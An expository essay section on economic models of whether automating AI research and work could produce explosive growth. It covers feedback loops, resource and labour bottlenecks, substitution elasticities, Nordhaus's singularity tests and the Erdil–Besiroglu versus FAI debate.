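Progress in one field speeds up research in others, which a single equation for technology does not show. Better chips, for example, let the same budget run more AI systems, which can work on software, medicine or chips themselves. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors with such links and a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these feedbacks outweighs the rising difficulty of research.

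Feedback loops that are too weak to produce explosive growth separately can produce it together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in both software and chips, and that a 1% improvement in chips does the same. Neither sector could grow explosively on its own. But if both improve by 1%, the next round improves each by 1.2%, and the round after that by 1.44%.

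Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating AI progress alone: 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements about progress in AI, which need not translate into equally fast growth in output.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use estimates of the returns to research to calculate how much automation would cause explosive growth. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much less than those of other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

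Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate without causing an explosion. The effect is large because each round of improvement leads to another, even when the rounds get smaller. If each round is half the size of the last (a loop strength of 0.5), the total improvement is twice the initial one. At a loop strength of 0.9, it is ten times the initial one.

The 13% threshold is little indication of when output would explode. Just above it, the explosion could be many decades away. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues find an explosion within six years.

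Both the threshold and the six-year result depend on the assumption that tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, under which slow progress in human tasks cannot hold back everything else. If human tasks did become bottlenecks, adding AI workers would bring smaller and smaller gains. Davidson and colleagues show that growth could still explode, but only if machines took over new tasks fast enough to make up for these shrinking gains.

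## What could bring diminishing returns back, and what the data show

Tasks that require human labor are one possible bottleneck. An economy that automated all of them would still need land, minerals and energy, which investment cannot increase without limit.

### Fixed resources

Suppose machines do all the work, and output depends on capital and a fixed amount of land, W, in a Cobb–Douglas function:

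Y = A·K^α·W^(1−α).

This is Solow's model with land in place of labour, so the upper Inada condition holds again and capital alone cannot sustain growth. Growth can still be very fast if technology improves, because its long-run rate is again g/(1−α), where g is the rate of technological progress and α is capital's share of income. Trammell and Korinek suppose that land earns 5% of income, so full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If g is 1% a year, long-run growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year.

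Growth could take a very long time to reach that rate. If output starts at a third of the capital stock, with a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, growth begins at about 4% a year and takes about 80 years to reach 10%. If machines are so productive that output starts at twice the capital stock, growth begins at 44% and slows towards 20%.

Land would not prevent an explosion either, once research runs on capital. With 1−α at 0.05, even the low economy-wide estimate of returns to research, 1/3, gives the feedback loop a strength of 6.7, far above the threshold of 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. If returns to research are 0.32, the inputs that investment can increase need a combined exponent of only 0.68 to sustain the loop, so fixed resources would have to earn about 32% of income to break it. Trammell and Korinek report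 that natural resources earn less than 5%, and that this share is not rising appreciably.

Growth stops if technology stands still. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which minerals have an exponent of 10% and the only progress is that machines take over more tasks each year. Capital accumulates to a fixed level and stays there.

A resource that is a gross complement to capital is a more serious obstacle. As machines multiply, the resource's share of income rises towards 100% and output approaches a ceiling. The ceiling depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the resource and everything else. If a resource earns 5% of income today, and its supply and the efficiency of its use stay fixed, output could grow at most 160,000-fold with σ at 0.8, 20-fold at 0.5, and 2.7-fold at 0.25. With σ at 0.5, the resource's share would pass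 32% once output had grown a little more than sixfold.

Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often well below 1 over short periods but significantly higher over longer ones. They take this to suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to get more out of each unit. If that progress fell behind, resources would slow growth even in a fully automated economy, though probably after a period of acceleration.

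Current use of energy and land is far below physical limits. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu use more cautious figures and still find room for a thousandfold increase in energy use and nearly a hundredfold increase in built-up land. If resource use rose in step with output, a hundredfold increase would allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. These figures measure the resources available, but are little help in estimating how fast anyone could build the power stations and mines to use them.

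### Tasks that only people can do

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that food now takes a small part of most budgets in rich countries, and spending has moved to services whose productivity is harder to raise. This effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, could also limit growth from AI if the tasks done by machines become cheap and most spending goes to the tasks humans still do.

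Aghion and colleagues build this into a model in which output requires many tasks. Machines can do a share m of them and only people can do the rest. Capital spreads evenly over the machine tasks and workers over the human ones. If σ between tasks is 0.5, and technology is otherwise fixed, output is

Y = 1/(m²/K + (1−m)²/L).

As capital grows without limit, the first term in the bracket goes to zero and output approaches L/(1−m)². The upper Inada condition therefore holds for any fixed m below 1. But automation raises this ceiling, because the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Halving the share of tasks done by humans quadruples the ceiling.

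In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines do 95% of the tasks after 300 years and almost all of them eventually, yet growth stays near 2% a year and capital's share of income levels off at about one-third, with the rest going to people. If human tasks disappear at 1% a year, the ceiling rises at 2% a year, and output grows at the same rate. With a saving rate of 21% and depreciation of 5%, the formula gives a long-run capital share of (0.02 + 0.05)/0.21, or one-third.

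This result depends on the speed of automation. In a footnote crediting the economist Pascual Restrepo, Aghion and colleagues add that if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share goes to 100% and the economy becomes an AK economy. Korinek and Suh also work out what happens to wages. The table applies their results to the same example.

| Human tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Labour's long-run share | Long-run wage growth |
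|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 4% | 8% | 38% | 8% |
| 12% | 16% | 0 | 8% |
| 20% | 16% | 0 | 0 |

Growth cannot exceed 16% a year here, because that is how fast capital accumulates when machines do everything. When automation advances by up to 8% a year, it determines the growth rate, and labour keeps part of the income. Above 8%, capital accumulates too slowly to exploit all the newly automated tasks, so labour's share of income goes to zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it goes to one between 8% and 16%, but their equations give zero.) Above 16%, there is so little capital for each automated task that people go back to doing some of them, and earn no more than machines do.

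Full automation ends the bottleneck. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth is about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but settles at 18% if they can do every task within 20 years. In the latter case, wages collapse shortly before the last task is automated. Which case applies depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh argue that there may be, since the brain's computing power is finite, but that society might still reserve some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people.

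The 2% simulation also assumes that machines never get better at tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this is too extreme, since the plough gave way to the tractor and the tractor to the combine harvester. If machines both took over new tasks and improved at old ones, either growth or capital's share would tend to rise over time.

Even with a permanent bottleneck, growth could be very fast for a time. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if 10% of tasks still require humans and σ is 0.5, automating the rest could raise output 100-fold. Spread over 17 years, that is growth of more than 30% a year. If 25% of tasks still require humans and σ is 1/3, the gain is only eightfold. Both results assume that machines become practically unlimited in the tasks they can do. This is a strong assumption, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware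 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

The gains would also come late. In the formula above, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling fourfold, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. Slow growth during the early stages of automation is therefore weak evidence against fast growth at the end. A burst is mainly avoidable if automation takes a long time. A 10,000-fold rise in output means growth of 12% a year if it takes 80 years, but 30% a year if it takes 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition, but they concede that physical work such as general-purpose robotics could prove much harder to automate than office work.

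### Tasks that machines can do but not improve

Some tasks might be easy to automate but hard to do more efficiently. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power stations. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power stations has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. If both are essential and σ is below 1, slow progress in power generation eventually limits growth, however fast computing improves. They suggest that this has already happened, since computing became vastly cheaper without economic growth accelerating.

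This obstacle differs from the shortage of workers because capital can still sustain growth at a constant rate if machines can do every task. Firms can build more power stations as well as more computers. But growth can't keep accelerating unless the tasks that are hardest to improve keep improving. A superintelligent AI system that could not get more out of a unit of fuel might therefore run an economy that grew quickly but never explosively.

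### How easily capital has replaced labour so far

Most economic models use the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is 1. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021; journal version 2022) by collecting 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb–Douglas look reasonable.

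They then corrected for publication bias. In an unbiased literature, the size of an estimate should not depend on how imprecise it is. But if researchers prefer to report positive and statistically significant results, an imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach significance, so large estimates and large errors appear together. Removing this pattern lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they considered best, such as comparing industries instead of countries, lowered it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.6.

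If capital earns a third of income and technology is fixed, unlimited capital would raise output per worker 38-fold at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.9, but by only 50% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.3. The estimate of 0.3 depends on a choice of best methods that Gechert and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective, but even 0.5 is well below the values above 1 that growth from capital alone requires. An elasticity of 0.5 also counts against models that rely on Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) for partial automation to cause explosive growth.

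These estimates describe machines that needed people to work with them. In the task model, the measured σ between capital and labour would be 0.5 whether machines could do 10% or 99% of tasks, provided capital was plentiful. Once machines could do the last task, it would jump to infinity, even though σ between tasks had not changed. A low σ in past data therefore shows that people have been essential for something, but not how long they will remain essential.

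There is less evidence on AI itself. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless σ between AI and labour is well above standard estimates. But Yango assumes the value of σ, and much of the evidence he cites for it comes from robots and earlier automation. He also cites an estimate by Korinek and a co-author that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, which shows how fast one kind of capital can accumulate but not how well it replaces people.

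### Looking for signs of acceleration

Economists can also look for the changes that should come before an explosion. Nordhaus proposed tests for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021). He argues that cheaper computing can transform growth only if information easily replaces other inputs, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". If information does replace them easily, capital's share of income should rise and growth should accelerate. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on a 2015 version, his simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year shows both, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

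One test uses US consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. The categories with the fastest-falling prices generally took a shrinking share of budgets, as Baumol's cost disease implies. Their share would have grown if people had readily switched to whatever was becoming cheaper. This test bears only on how fast consumption can grow, since unbounded growth in Nordhaus's model requires easy substitution in production.

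The evidence on production supported the same conclusion. As Trammell and Korinek summarise the 2021 results, capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock was not rising rapidly. Capital's share of income had risen modestly at most, and computers need not be the reason. The commentary on the 2015 version counts four of six predictions as rejected. Trammell and Korinek add that one of the two has extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions, and that there is little sign in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machines are taking over the production of machines.

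The tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2025, but weaker evidence about the following decades. Trammell and Korinek point out that if research were automated first, the change could be nearly discontinuous and give little warning in economic statistics. In the task model, early data are also a limited guide to later growth, because most of the gains from automation arrive with the last few tasks.

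### How likely explosive growth is

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and concluded that growth above 30% a year this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work. They base this on the research loop, the one-off gains from automation, and a calculation of how fast firms could build digital workers. In that calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year without any technological progress if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They use 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power to put the cost at $15,000. At that cost, growth of 30% requires a saving rate of at least 20%.

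The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range the researchers consider, no saving rate is high enough at those prices. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and depreciation. If capital and computers wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. Falling hardware prices would lower it. The researchers give low odds to each objection, including regulation, but warn against high confidence because the models have never been tested under such conditions.

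The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published a sceptical response in 2023. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* accepts that AI could speed growth up dramatically for a time but doubts that 30% a year could last. One argument is that returns to research will fall from 0.32 towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Nobody can rule this out, and a large enough fall would break the loop. Another is that progress in one industry does not carry over to the next: people tire of pizza, and ideas for making pizza do not necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. This is a fair criticism of models with a single level of technology, though AI that can do any job could help make both foods.

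FAI also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. This would make growth fade as productivity rose, but only if returns to capital still diminish, as they do in an ordinary economy. In an AK economy, constant additions to A would keep raising the growth rate.

FAI's objection about demand is harder to assess. FAI argues that people have only 24 hours a day to consume, and that production would outrun consumption if owners reinvested everything in more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even if people insist on human providers for 5% to 10% of what they buy, output could still rise at least a thousandfold. This addresses a preference for human services, but not the possibility that people lose interest in buying more of anything. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that computer production, energy use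 and military strength could grow explosively even if consumer spending did not.

### Limits at infinity and growth over decades

Data cannot establish whether the upper Inada condition holds, because the condition describes what happens as capital per worker grows without limit, and every observation comes from a finite level. Two production functions can match at every level observed so far, yet at higher levels the marginal product of capital may approach zero in one and level off above zero in the other.

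The condition matters less for the coming decades than this might suggest. With fixed technology, growth eventually ends if capital's exponent is even slightly below 1, which is why FAI objects that the AK model is a knife-edge case. But that end can be extremely remote. In the land economy with an exponent of 0.95, a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and no technological progress, growth starts at 43% a year if output is initially twice the capital stock. It stays above 30% for almost 17 years, during which output rises about 380-fold. By the formula, growth would stop only after output had risen by a factor of 10^19, and physical limits would make the formula useless long before then. If output instead starts at a third of the capital stock, growth starts at about 3% a year and slows from there.
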